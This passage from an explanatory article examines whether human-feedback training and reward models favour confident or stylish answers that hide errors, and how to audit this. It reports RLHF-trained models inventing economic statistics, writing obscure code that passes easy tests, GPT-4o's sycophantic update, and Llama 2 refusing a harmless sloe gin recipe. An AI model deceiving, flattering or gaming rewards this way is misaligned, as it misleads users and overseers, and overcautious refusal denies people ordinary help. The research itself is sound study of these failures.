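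A reward for style could arise without any hidden errors. Answers with jargon may have won in the training data because knowledgeable writers use more of it, and reward models may have learned to reward the jargon instead of the knowledge. Answers with lists won more often, 65.5% of the time when only one answer had them, but the reward models mostly agreed with people about lists in the controlled test.

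Vagueness is the feature most closely related to missed errors. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may favour vague answers because vague statements are harder to prove false, so raters penalise them less. This is the same mechanism as with tone, except that vagueness also changes the claims. The study did not test this explanation, and in its controlled comparisons people often disagreed when the models chose the vague answer.

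### Correcting the reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected the preference for direct answers without retraining the reward models. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an activation, before computing the final score. They averaged the activations of hedged answers and those of direct answers, and took the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the part of each activation that lies along this direction:

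$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{p}$ is the hedging direction scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the correction strength, which was 1 for hedging.

After the correction, hedging the right answer changed accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. Averaged over the question sets, the models preferred direct wording for 59–72% of the right answers they had ranked correctly, but for only 30–54% of the wrong answers. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The models evidently encoded some information about which answers were right, but the general penalty on hedging had obscured it.

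The method has limits. Most of these tests used questions with known answers and one particular hedging phrase. Similar corrections for flattery did not work well, because they also reduced the models' agreement with users who were right. The best strength for the correction also varied. In a related test, Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between a reward model favouring the label "high" confidence and getting the question right. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the full correction lowered this correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength correction left it unchanged.

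Efforts to remove a preference during training can also overcorrect. On school mathematics problems, the older OpenAssistant model picked the right solution over a wrong one 49.5% of the time, and 83.7% of the time when the right solution was padded to more than twice its length. Skywork-Qwen-8B, whose developers had tried to prevent a preference for long answers, fell from 84.9% to 71.0% with the same change.

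To reduce formatting bias, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to produce two scores, one for quality and one for format. They trained the sum of the two to predict raters' choices and penalized any correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items. This lowered the preference for bold text from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. Deleting every pair that contained either format reduced the bias about as much, but it removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

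Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training examples in which the rejected answer had extra jargon, padding or another unwanted feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness, by 22.8 points, but rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and flattery, which the original models had favoured no more than people did.

All these methods can reduce a preference for style, but none of them finds the errors that raters missed. For example, the first correction that Leng and colleagues propose for stated confidence trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the winning answer and low confidence on the losing one. If the winning answer contains an error that the rater overlooked, the reward model still learns to prefer high confidence on that answer.

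Their second method needs no new reward model. It adjusts the reward for each answer according to how its score compares with recent ones:

$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the reward model's score for the answer without its confidence statement, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 points by stating a confidence of 0.9, and one that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8 by stating the same confidence. A wrong answer that the reward model mistakenly scores above average would therefore gain from stating high confidence. Both methods made the trained models' stated confidence more accurate in tests, so the reward model's scores must have been right often enough to be useful.

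*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) checks each answer against a known solution instead of relying on raters. Part of its reward uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A confidence of 0.9 brings a penalty of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so sounding sure no longer helps a wrong answer. This method requires questions whose answers a developer can verify, but developers often collect human preferences because they have no such check.

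## Does training on human feedback produce answers that are harder to check?

RLHF can make a model's mistakes harder for people to catch, at least when the reward depends little on the facts. In three tests by Wen and colleagues, people approved 30–47% of wrong outputs before training and 48–70% afterwards. But a later reexamination found that, in two of the tests, the training code left most of each story out of the question-answering model's input and all of it out of the reward model's, so it is unclear how often RLHF has this effect in ordinary training. Much of what misled people was invented evidence rather than style.

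### Two chatbots compared

To look for an effect of RLHF on tone, Hosking and colleagues (2023) plotted the average quality score against the average assertiveness rating for each model and tone instruction in their experiment. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality. Hosking and colleagues suggested that RLHF had probably improved Llama 2's answers but may have increased their assertiveness even more.

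Hosking and colleagues called this evidence preliminary, and it is weak. The models came from different companies and differed in size and training data, any of which could affect tone. Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, so both models had learned from human preferences. The main known difference in method was that Llama 2 was trained on-policy, meaning it kept writing new answers during training and learned from their scores. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, whose model came out as the most "humble".

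Llama 2 also followed instructions about style more closely than the other models, and its quality scores tended to drop more when it followed them. When told to be assertive, it may therefore have given very confident answers of modest quality. That could produce the same pattern even if RLHF had not changed the model's normal tone. When asked about sloe gin with no instruction about tone, Llama 2 warned that making it could be harmful or illegal, while Command gave a recipe.

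To isolate the effect of RLHF, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without it. They would also have to measure how many errors people miss, since a more assertive model might make fewer errors.

### The same model before and after training

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a model to do a task, trained it further with RLHF, and asked people to judge outputs from before and after the RLHF stage without telling them which were which.

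In the reading task, the model received a question about a story and two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The wrong answer had fooled the most people in an earlier study. Wen and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B and ran RLHF twice, with a different reward model each time. The "task-specific" reward model imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments about such stories. The "general" reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two AI models.

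Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the outputs. Each had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the stories, but these averaged about 5,000 tokens, far too long to read in that time.

In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote short programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements to train a reward model for this task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose two easy tests because people in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness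 and people's verdicts (0.49).

People used a five-step scale to rate their confidence that an output was correct, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct judgements. The table shows the results for 250 questions per task.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved | Judgements that were wrong | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
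| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The outputs were barely more correct after RLHF, yet people approved more of them. The first column of results covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. This makes the comparison fairer, because RLHF might otherwise have removed the easy errors and left the hard ones.

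With the task-specific reward model, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers. They would have done better by tossing a coin.

### Sensitivity or criterion?

The last two columns of the table help to separate lost sensitivity from a higher criterion. When people approve one more wrong output, both the approval rate and the rate of wrong judgements rise. When they approve one more right output, approval rises but wrong judgements fall. If the share of wrong outputs $w$ stays about the same, the change in the false alarm rate $F$ is therefore:

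$$\Delta F = \frac{\Delta E - \Delta A}{2(1-w)}$$

Here $\Delta E$ is the change in the share of judgements that were wrong and $\Delta A$ is the change in approval. If half of the answers to the reading questions were right, false alarms rose by about 10 percentage points with the task-specific reward model and fell by about 2 with the general one. For programs, the formula gives almost no change for any $w$.

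Misses rose by 18 to 24 points while false alarms stayed roughly level or increased. Sensitivity must have fallen, because a higher criterion alone would have reduced false alarms. If about a third of the programs were correct, $d'$ for programs fell from about 0.9 to 0.45. For reading, it fell from around 0.4 to zero or below. The criterion also rose in at least some of these cases. These estimates are based on published averages and count people who were unsure as having flagged an error.

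Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the decline. People used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on programs after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% of the people who judged answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward model, 76% of those who judged answers from the one trained with the general reward model, and 90% of those who judged programs.

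Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct, and had people judge the answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made errors harder to catch. For the reading task, though, a simpler explanation is that the reward didn't depend on the quality of the arguments, so the model wrote unconvincing ones and people often answered that they were unsure.

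### Invented evidence and unreadable code

The models' arguments differed in content as well as style. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the version after RLHF did it more convincingly. To support one wrong answer about whether free access to journals would increase publishers' funds, it invented economic studies with percentages and dollar amounts. The person judging the answer wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The version before RLHF sometimes invented evidence that was nonsensical or irrelevant.

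The earlier model also contradicted itself more. In one case it began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake easy to spot. After RLHF, arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and their logical flaws were subtler.

Some of this overlaps with style, since statistics can make a text sound authoritative. But an invented statistic is false in any tone, so removing the stylistic differences between answers would leave the invented evidence in place. Wen and colleagues did not measure hedges, boosters or assertiveness, so we can't tell from their results whether the model's tone changed or how much a change in tone contributed.

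The programs are a better example of style, because two programs can do the same thing while one is much easier to read. After RLHF, incorrect programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated control flow. In one case, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its structure was clear enough for a person to spot the error. The program written after RLHF passed only 26.8%, but it was hard to follow, so the person relied on test cases instead, and the program passed all of those.

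Incorrect programs written after RLHF were harder to catch by testing, as well as harder to read. They often passed all of the three to five tests that people wrote, while incorrect programs from before RLHF typically failed the first. The later programs also contained fewer of the obvious slips that people looked for, such as reading past the end of a list. The reward had favoured programs that worked on simple cases, which were mostly what people tested.

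Wen and colleagues also tried checking the programs automatically with a classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It did little better than guessing, although a similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found two serious problems in the code for the reading task. During RLHF, the code cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story.

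The model therefore usually had to guess, and the reward model could not check whether the guess was right or a quotation was real, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The published starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

They then reran the training with the general reward model, but gave the full story to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

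Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, so they also tried the new model and prompts with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that most of the improvement required the full stories. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline depended on the older model or its prompts. This doesn't show whether people would have been misled, because in the original experiment people approved many more wrong answers even though accuracy hardly fell.

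The original team replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They added that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They still considered the deception unintended, because they had neither instructed the model to deceive people nor directly rewarded it for doing so.

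The reply about limited time is partly convincing. Hurried raters do miss errors, but a rater with three minutes and the story can at least search for a quotation, while the reward model couldn't check anything. The judgements used to train the task-specific reward model also came from people with no time limit. Raters' lack of time is also no reason to hide the story from the model answering the question. The paper presented its setup as standard and did not mention either choice.

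### What survives the reexamination

Even so, people did approve more wrong answers after this training, and they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment shows that when the reward favours plausible arguments regardless of the facts, a model can learn to write arguments that mislead readers who have limited time. It doesn't show that RLHF usually has this effect, or how large the effect would be with a better reward.

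The rerun does not show that the effect goes away, either. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the remaining wrong answers were. They could be harder to catch even though accuracy rose. Suppose people approved wrong answers at the same rates as in the original experiment, 46.7% before training and 70.2% afterwards. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the number of wrong answers they approved per 100 questions would still fall, from about 24 to about 20.

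The programming result has been challenged less, partly because nobody has rerun it. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about 35% of the programming problems and limited each program to 384 tokens. They suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense programs, which are harder to read. However, the model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for passing every test misled people less. If that model had the same limits, they can't fully explain the result, and the reward for passing two easy tests must have mattered too. That reward came from a rule that the researchers wrote, not from preference data.

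### Feedback from users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after training it on feedback from users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers were too focused on pleasing people. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release.

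OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a new reward in the GPT‑4o update based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but it did not isolate the effect of the ratings. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

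OpenAI's tests before release also relied partly on users' opinions. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's other evaluations generally looked good, though none of the evaluations used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. A test based on users' approval is unlikely to reveal a fault that the same approval rewarded during training.

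This case differs from the usual way of collecting preference data. Users rate answers about their own lives and opinions, so they have a personal reason to like agreement. Paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's question, follow written instructions, and may have to check facts. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led models to mislead people in practice, but don't think this shows how often training on paid raters' judgements does so. OpenAI reported no figures on factual errors. The episode is good evidence that feedback can reward answers people like for bad reasons, but not that users overlooked mistakes.

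### A grader that rewards hedging

Training on preferences can make a model sound less confident. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, for a model that answers questions about images. Its training data came from an AI grader, GPT-4V, which had rated answers written by 12 models.

They first compared preferred and rejected answers of similar length. The preferred answers contained 2,664 hedges, such as "appears to be" and "possibly", compared with 1,794 in the rejected ones, a ratio of 1.48. They then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the grader's preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The table shows how the model's answers changed on three sets of test questions.

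| Test | Hedges before | Hedges after | Answers with a hedge before | Answers with a hedge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | 1,413 | 3,075 | 79% | 98% |
| Object HalBench | 441 | 1,046 | 77% | 100% |
| MMHal-Bench | 20 | 142 | 11% | 55% |

In total, the trained model used about 2.3 times as many hedges. These are raw counts, so longer answers could account for some of the increase. This comparison is still much cleaner than the one between Llama 2 and Command, because the same model wrote both sets of answers.

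It is less clear that the grader rewarded hedging itself. Some of the 12 models may have both hedged more and described images more accurately, so the grader could have been rewarding accuracy. Liang and colleagues tested the effect of style by adding hedges, a stock opening phrase and a sentence of filler to 96 answers without changing their claims about the image. Three newer AI graders scored the altered answers slightly higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average, and flagged one to three fewer answers as containing invented details. This shows that style affected the graders' judgments, but not which of the three additions was responsible.

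By contrast, the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised hedged answers. The difference could come from the grader, the task or the wording. "There appears to be a bench" is a normal way to describe a picture, whereas "I'm not entirely sure" draws attention to the speaker's doubt. Whatever the cause, a model trained on preferences can become more or less assertive depending on what the grader rewards.

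More hedging would not necessarily make errors easier to catch. When 98% or 100% of answers contain a hedge, readers can't use its presence to decide which answers to check. Liang and colleagues didn't test whether the model hedged its false claims more than its true ones, or whether people found more errors in its answers.

### Confidence inside the model

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions. The researchers asked 22,267 factual questions and recorded the average probability each model assigned to the tokens of its answer. After post-training, the models gave 10 to 35 times as many wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95%.

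The models also gave more right answers at that level, so the increase in wrong ones partly reflects higher probabilities in general. A better measure of how far one could trust such an answer is the share of them that were wrong, which one can calculate from the published counts:

| Model | Wrong before post-training | Wrong after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6% | 25.6% |
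| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.7% | 23.5% |

High internal confidence was therefore a much weaker sign of accuracy after post-training. If a model's tone matched these probabilities, readers would have less reason to trust its confident answers. But readers don't see the probabilities, and Huang and colleagues measured neither the wording of the answers nor people's ability to find errors in them. A wordier answer can also score higher because it contains more predictable words. This may explain part of the increase, since the increase was smaller when the models completed a bare prompt instead of replying in a chat format. It was still 4- to 14-fold in the three models tested this way.

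Automated checks became less useful. One common method asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement among its answers as a warning sign. Its score for separating right from wrong answers fell from 0.78 before post-training to 0.51 afterwards, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A post-trained model often gave the same false answer every time.

Post-training includes both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and training on preferences. Huang and colleagues attribute part of the overconfidence to the preference stage, and the formula for DPO suggests why. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the method minimises:

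$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a change counts. The loss shrinks as the gap between the two answers grows but never reaches zero, so further training on the same pair keeps widening the gap, even if the preferred answer is false or the two are almost equally good. When Huang and colleagues limited how far the gap could grow for uncertain answers, Mistral-7B produced up to 35.3% fewer high-confidence wrong answers than with ordinary DPO.

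Overconfidence can also arise when no rater has made a mistake. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with different methods. Supervised fine-tuning left the model's confidence well matched to its accuracy, while DPO and reinforcement learning made the match worse. In the DPO data, the preferred answer was always the training label and the rejected one was a random wrong option or an empty string, so nobody had chosen between a confident and a hesitant answer. When a model becomes overconfident after preference training, the training method itself may therefore be responsible.

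## How can one test whether style is hiding errors in a dataset?

The most direct test is an experiment in which raters judge the same claims, some true and some false, in several styles. Researchers can use the shares of flawed and sound answers flagged in each style to calculate whether style changes raters' ability to spot errors (sensitivity) or how suspicious they must be before they flag an answer (criterion). Park and colleagues came closest to running this experiment, but the rates they published for each tone appear to combine flawed and sound explanations. A developer can also look for signs of hidden errors in existing preference data, which costs less but makes it harder to rule out other causes.

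### Writing the answers

The experimenter needs perhaps 200 questions, each with two answers that differ in one fact. If the question is who designed Hearst Castle, one answer correctly names Julia Morgan and the other names Giancarlo Fabbroni. A language model then writes each answer in a plain style and a confident one, giving four versions per question. Because all four versions answer the same question, differences between topics don't affect the comparison. Park and colleagues, by contrast, gave each scenario either clean reasoning or one type of error, so their flawed and clean explanations were about different situations.

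Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In the same experiment, readers caught 39% of omissions but more than 65% of contradictions and invented details. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common mistake in explanations that six AI models wrote without planted errors. Planting the three types in equal numbers gives an average detection rate of 58%. If 60% of natural errors were omissions and the rest were split evenly between the other two types, the rate would be about 51%. An audit with too few omissions would probably also understate the effect of tone, which was largest for omissions.

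One solution is to start with wrong answers that a model actually gave and fix the mistake in each to make the correct version. Someone has to find the mistakes first, though, so the audit will still leave out the errors that are hardest to find.

Rewriting the answers is cheap. For *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. They wanted to measure how single features of a text affect a reward model's score, but found that GPT-4o also made changes they hadn't asked for. In one test, they added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then told GPT-4o to make the reviews begin with a consonant. It fixed the typos as well. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so changing the opening letter appeared to have raised the score.

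Rewriting a text to change one feature can change others too, so the remedy is to rewrite the rewrite and compare the two versions. In one example, the first rewrite of a review began with a consonant and had no typos. The second began with a vowel, like the original, and also had no typos. Both scored −5.6, so the opening letter had made no difference. In an audit, the experimenter would turn each original answer into a confident version, turn that back into a plain one, and show raters only the two rewrites.

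This method works if the unwanted changes are equally likely in both directions and have the same effect whatever the style. Reber and colleagues tested it on reward models, not people. The first condition may fail for tone, because a model may be more likely to drop a claim or make it vaguer when adding hedges than when adding boosters.

Someone other than the rewriter should check that the versions make the same claims. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used two AI models to score edits from 1 to 10, partly on how well they preserved the rest of the text, but one of the models had also made the edits. Park and colleagues used an AI model and then two human annotators to check their planted errors. In a sample of 120 explanations, the annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% and found an unintended one in 3.3%. For the tone edits, however, Park and colleagues describe checking only length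 and the number of hedges and boosters. A stricter check would have people list the factual claims in each version without seeing the others, and discard any item whose lists differ by more than the planted error.

Hedges are also a problem because they are arguably part of the claim. "Fabbroni may have designed it" is wrong about the architect, but a strict reader could say it asserts nothing false. The instructions should tell raters to flag a wrong name even if it is hedged.

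### Collecting flags and preferences

Each rater sees only one version of an item, chosen at random. A rater who saw both the Morgan and the Fabbroni answers would know that one of them was wrong.

It is less obvious whether the same rater should see both styles. Hedges in some answers may make raters more careful with the others, as in the medical experiment, and showing each rater only one style avoids this. But raters of preference data usually see a mixture, so a test that shows them both styles may better predict what happens in practice.

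One group of raters flags errors, and another chooses the better of two answers without being told to look for errors. The groups should be separate because Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that searching for errors can change which answer a rater prefers.

To avoid showing the second group two versions of one item, the experimenter can pair each version with the same rival answer from another model. If the confident Fabbroni answer beats this rival more often than the plain one does, the difference measures how much the confident tone helps a wrong answer. Comparing the two Morgan answers in the same way measures how much it helps a right one.

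### Calculating the effect of style

The hit rate $H$ and false alarm rate $F$ for each style give its $d'$ and $c$. If the judgements are independent, the standard error of $d'$ is:

$$\mathrm{SE}(d') = \sqrt{\frac{H(1-H)}{n_{\text{flawed}}\,\phi(z(H))^2} + \frac{F(1-F)}{n_{\text{sound}}\,\phi(z(F))^2}}$$

Here $n_{\text{flawed}}$ and $n_{\text{sound}}$ are the numbers of judgements of each kind of answer, and $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. The standard error of $c$ is half that of $d'$. With 390 judgements of each kind, a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 15%, the 95% confidence intervals are 1.04 ± 0.20 for $d'$ and 0.52 ± 0.10 for $c$.

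Judgements are not independent if each rater judges several answers, or if several raters judge the same one. A regression can allow for this. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, explain how to do this for experiments in which people judge whether a speaker is lying. Applied to rater $i$ and item $j$, their model is:

$$z(P_{ij}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 E + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 ES + u_i + v_i E + w_j$$

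$P_{ij}$ is the probability that the rater flags the answer. $E$ is +0.5 for a flawed answer and −0.5 for a sound one, and $S$ is 1 for the confident style and 0 for the plain one. The last two columns of the table give the coefficients for the hypothetical raters in the first section, with hedged answers as the baseline.

| Coefficient | Meaning | If only the criterion rises | If only sensitivity falls |
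|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta_0$ | $-c$ in the baseline style | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $\beta_1$ | $d'$ in the baseline style | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| $\beta_2$ | Change in $-c$ in the confident style | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| $\beta_3$ | Change in $d'$ in the confident style | 0.0 | −1.2 |

These meanings depend on how $E$ is coded. If $E$ were 0 for sound answers and 1 for flawed ones, $\beta_2$ would measure only the change in false alarms.

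The remaining terms are random effects that let raters differ in how readily they flag answers ($u_i$) and how well they spot errors ($v_i$), and let some items arouse more suspicion than others ($w_j$). If raters see both styles, the model should also let them differ in how they respond to style. Raters with no misses or no false alarms need no special correction, because the model estimates each rater's values partly from the other raters' data.

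Leaving out the item term can make a result look far too certain. In the notebook for *A tutorial for deception detection analysis* (Vuorre and Zloteanu, 2023), 106 people judge 40 videos each. The 95% interval for $d'$ is about ±0.37 with the item term and only ±0.09 without it. Each video contains either a lie or the truth, so a few honest people who look shifty can change the estimate considerably. *Some Evidence That Truth-Tellers Are More Attractive Than Liars* describes a first study that supported the researchers' hypotheses only when the analysis ignored differences between videos. Later studies with more statistical power supported them even when the analysis included those differences.

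This problem should be smaller in an audit with matched items, because every item appears in every version. In Vuorre and Zloteanu's data, groups with different training watched the same videos. The interval for the untrained group's $d'$ is about ±0.44, but the interval for the difference between that group and a trained one is only ±0.26.

Raters could also say how sure they are instead of answering yes or no. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* used three levels of certainty and a similar regression with two thresholds instead of one. One coefficient still measures the difference in criteria between groups, and another measures the difference in their ability to tell misspelled words from correct ones.

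### How many judgements are enough?

Suppose a confident tone lowers the hit rate from 50% to 40%, about as much as overall flags fell between the hedged and confident explanations in Park and colleagues' study. An audit would need about 390 independent judgements of flawed answers in each style to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level. It would also need about 390 judgements of sound answers in each style to measure false alarms, for a total of about 1,560 across two styles.

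That number is enough to detect the drop in hits, but often too small to show that it reflects a loss of sensitivity. If false alarms stay at 15%, $d'$ falls by 0.25, and the 95% interval for the change is about ±0.28, so the audit would detect the loss of sensitivity only about 43% of the time. Raising this to 80% takes about 960 judgements of each kind in each style, or 3,840 in total, which 384 raters could provide by judging ten answers each. The audit would need somewhat more judgements if those by the same rater tend to agree.

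A change in criterion alone is easier to detect. If false alarms also fell, from 15% to 10%, a test with 390 judgements of each kind would detect the shift more than 90% of the time.

Testing for an effect on preferences takes a much larger sample. Suppose confident wording raises the win rate of wrong answers from 50% to 55% and doesn't change the win rate of right ones. Detecting that difference with the same reliability takes about 3,100 comparisons for each of the four kinds of answer (right or wrong, with or without confident wording), or roughly 12,500 in total.

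### When errors are too common

Half the answers in this audit are flawed, which may make raters more alert than they are in ordinary work. Research on visual search has found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets people missed. Trained radiologists and security officers are also prone to this.

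*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* gives two possible reasons: people require stronger evidence before reporting a rare target, and they stop searching too soon. Requiring stronger evidence would raise the criterion, while stopping early could lower sensitivity. Checking facts differs from searching an image, but AI judges show a similar shift in criterion. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were AI-written. Telling them that 80% of the texts were AI-written, rather than 20%, moved their criterion by 1.19 on average but changed $d'$ by only 0.14.

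An audit full of errors could therefore overstate how many errors raters normally catch. It could also understate the effect of tone, since raters who have learned to check every answer have little reason to go by how confident it sounds. Making errors as rare as they are in the real dataset would address both problems, but if one answer in ten is flawed, getting 390 judgements of flawed answers in each style takes 3,900 judgements per style. A cheaper option is to give a smaller group of raters mostly sound answers and see whether the effect of style differs.

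The experimenter should also avoid feedback and runs of flawed answers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which people who were shown bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, later caught more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. Park and colleagues avoided such carry-over by showing each person a single explanation. That requires a new person for every judgement, and merely asking whether the reasoning contains an error may make people more vigilant.

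### Relabelling existing answers

Preference datasets rarely record which answers were wrong, but experts can check a random sample. If the original raters flagged errors, comparing their flags with the expert labels gives hit and false alarm rates for each style. The sample must include answers that nobody flagged, because checking only flagged answers would not reveal misses. If a fifth of the answers are wrong, experts must check about 1,950 answers in each style to find 390 flawed ones. For comparison, Hosking and colleagues checked 300 outputs across all their styles.

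Comparing how often raters miss errors in confident and less confident answers can show that they miss more in the confident ones, but not that the tone is the cause. The confident answers may make different claims, with errors that are harder to check.

Style may also influence the experts. Suppose 100 confident answers are wrong and raters flag 40 of them. If the experts find only 80 of the errors, including those 40, the raters' hit rate appears to be 50% instead of 40%, and the confident tone looks less harmful than it is. To reduce this risk, the experts can check a plain list of each answer's claims instead of the answer itself, without seeing the raters' verdicts.

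Hosking and colleagues served as the experts in their own study. If a confident tone made them miss errors too, the published figures understate how many errors the crowdworkers missed. But the researchers knew the hypothesis, which could have made them check assertive text more closely.

### Comparing preferences for right and wrong answers

Once the developer knows which answers are wrong, a regression can estimate whether confident wording helps those answers more:

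$$\ln\frac{P(\text{rater prefers answer 1})}{P(\text{rater prefers answer 2})} = b_1(S_1-S_2) + b_2(W_1-W_2) + b_3(S_1W_1-S_2W_2)$$

$S$ is 1 for a confident answer, and $W$ is 1 for a wrong one. The effect of confidence is $b_1$ for a right answer and $b_1+b_3$ for a wrong one, so a positive $b_3$ suggests that confidence is hiding errors. Mathematics or trivia questions are the cheapest to use, because an answer key can replace the experts.

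Style may be hiding errors even if $b_3$ is zero, because it may have reduced false alarms as much as hits. A positive $b_3$ doesn't prove that style is hiding errors, since models may write more confidently when their mistakes are minor, and raters may be right to penalize those mistakes less.

Style can also correlate with other qualities that raters like. For several reward models, Reber and colleagues compared the average scores of answers with and without a feature, then estimated the feature's effect by rewriting answers to add or remove it. The simple comparison gave much larger effects for length and complexity than the rewriting did. A simple comparison of people's votes could exaggerate the effect of style in the same way.

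### Time spent and sources opened

Rating software can record how long raters spend on an answer and which links they open. If raters spend less time per word and open fewer links when an answer sounds confident, they are probably checking it less. This would support the idea that style hides errors by discouraging checks.

Equal reading times don't rule out an effect of style, because raters can become less willing to flag errors without reading any faster. Wen and colleagues' reading task also showed that raters can spend a long time on an answer without understanding it. Park and colleagues discarded responses that took less than a minute, and the median was 6.8 minutes. Their hit rates stayed about the same when they excluded other fast responses, so haste alone probably doesn't explain the misses.

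### Repeating items to find inconsistent raters

If raters judge the same answer twice, the developer can see how much their verdicts depend on something other than the answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such inconsistencies in two datasets with 100-point scales. People rated chatbots' replies in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. A pair of similar items counted as inconsistent if the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 19.9% of pairs in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms.

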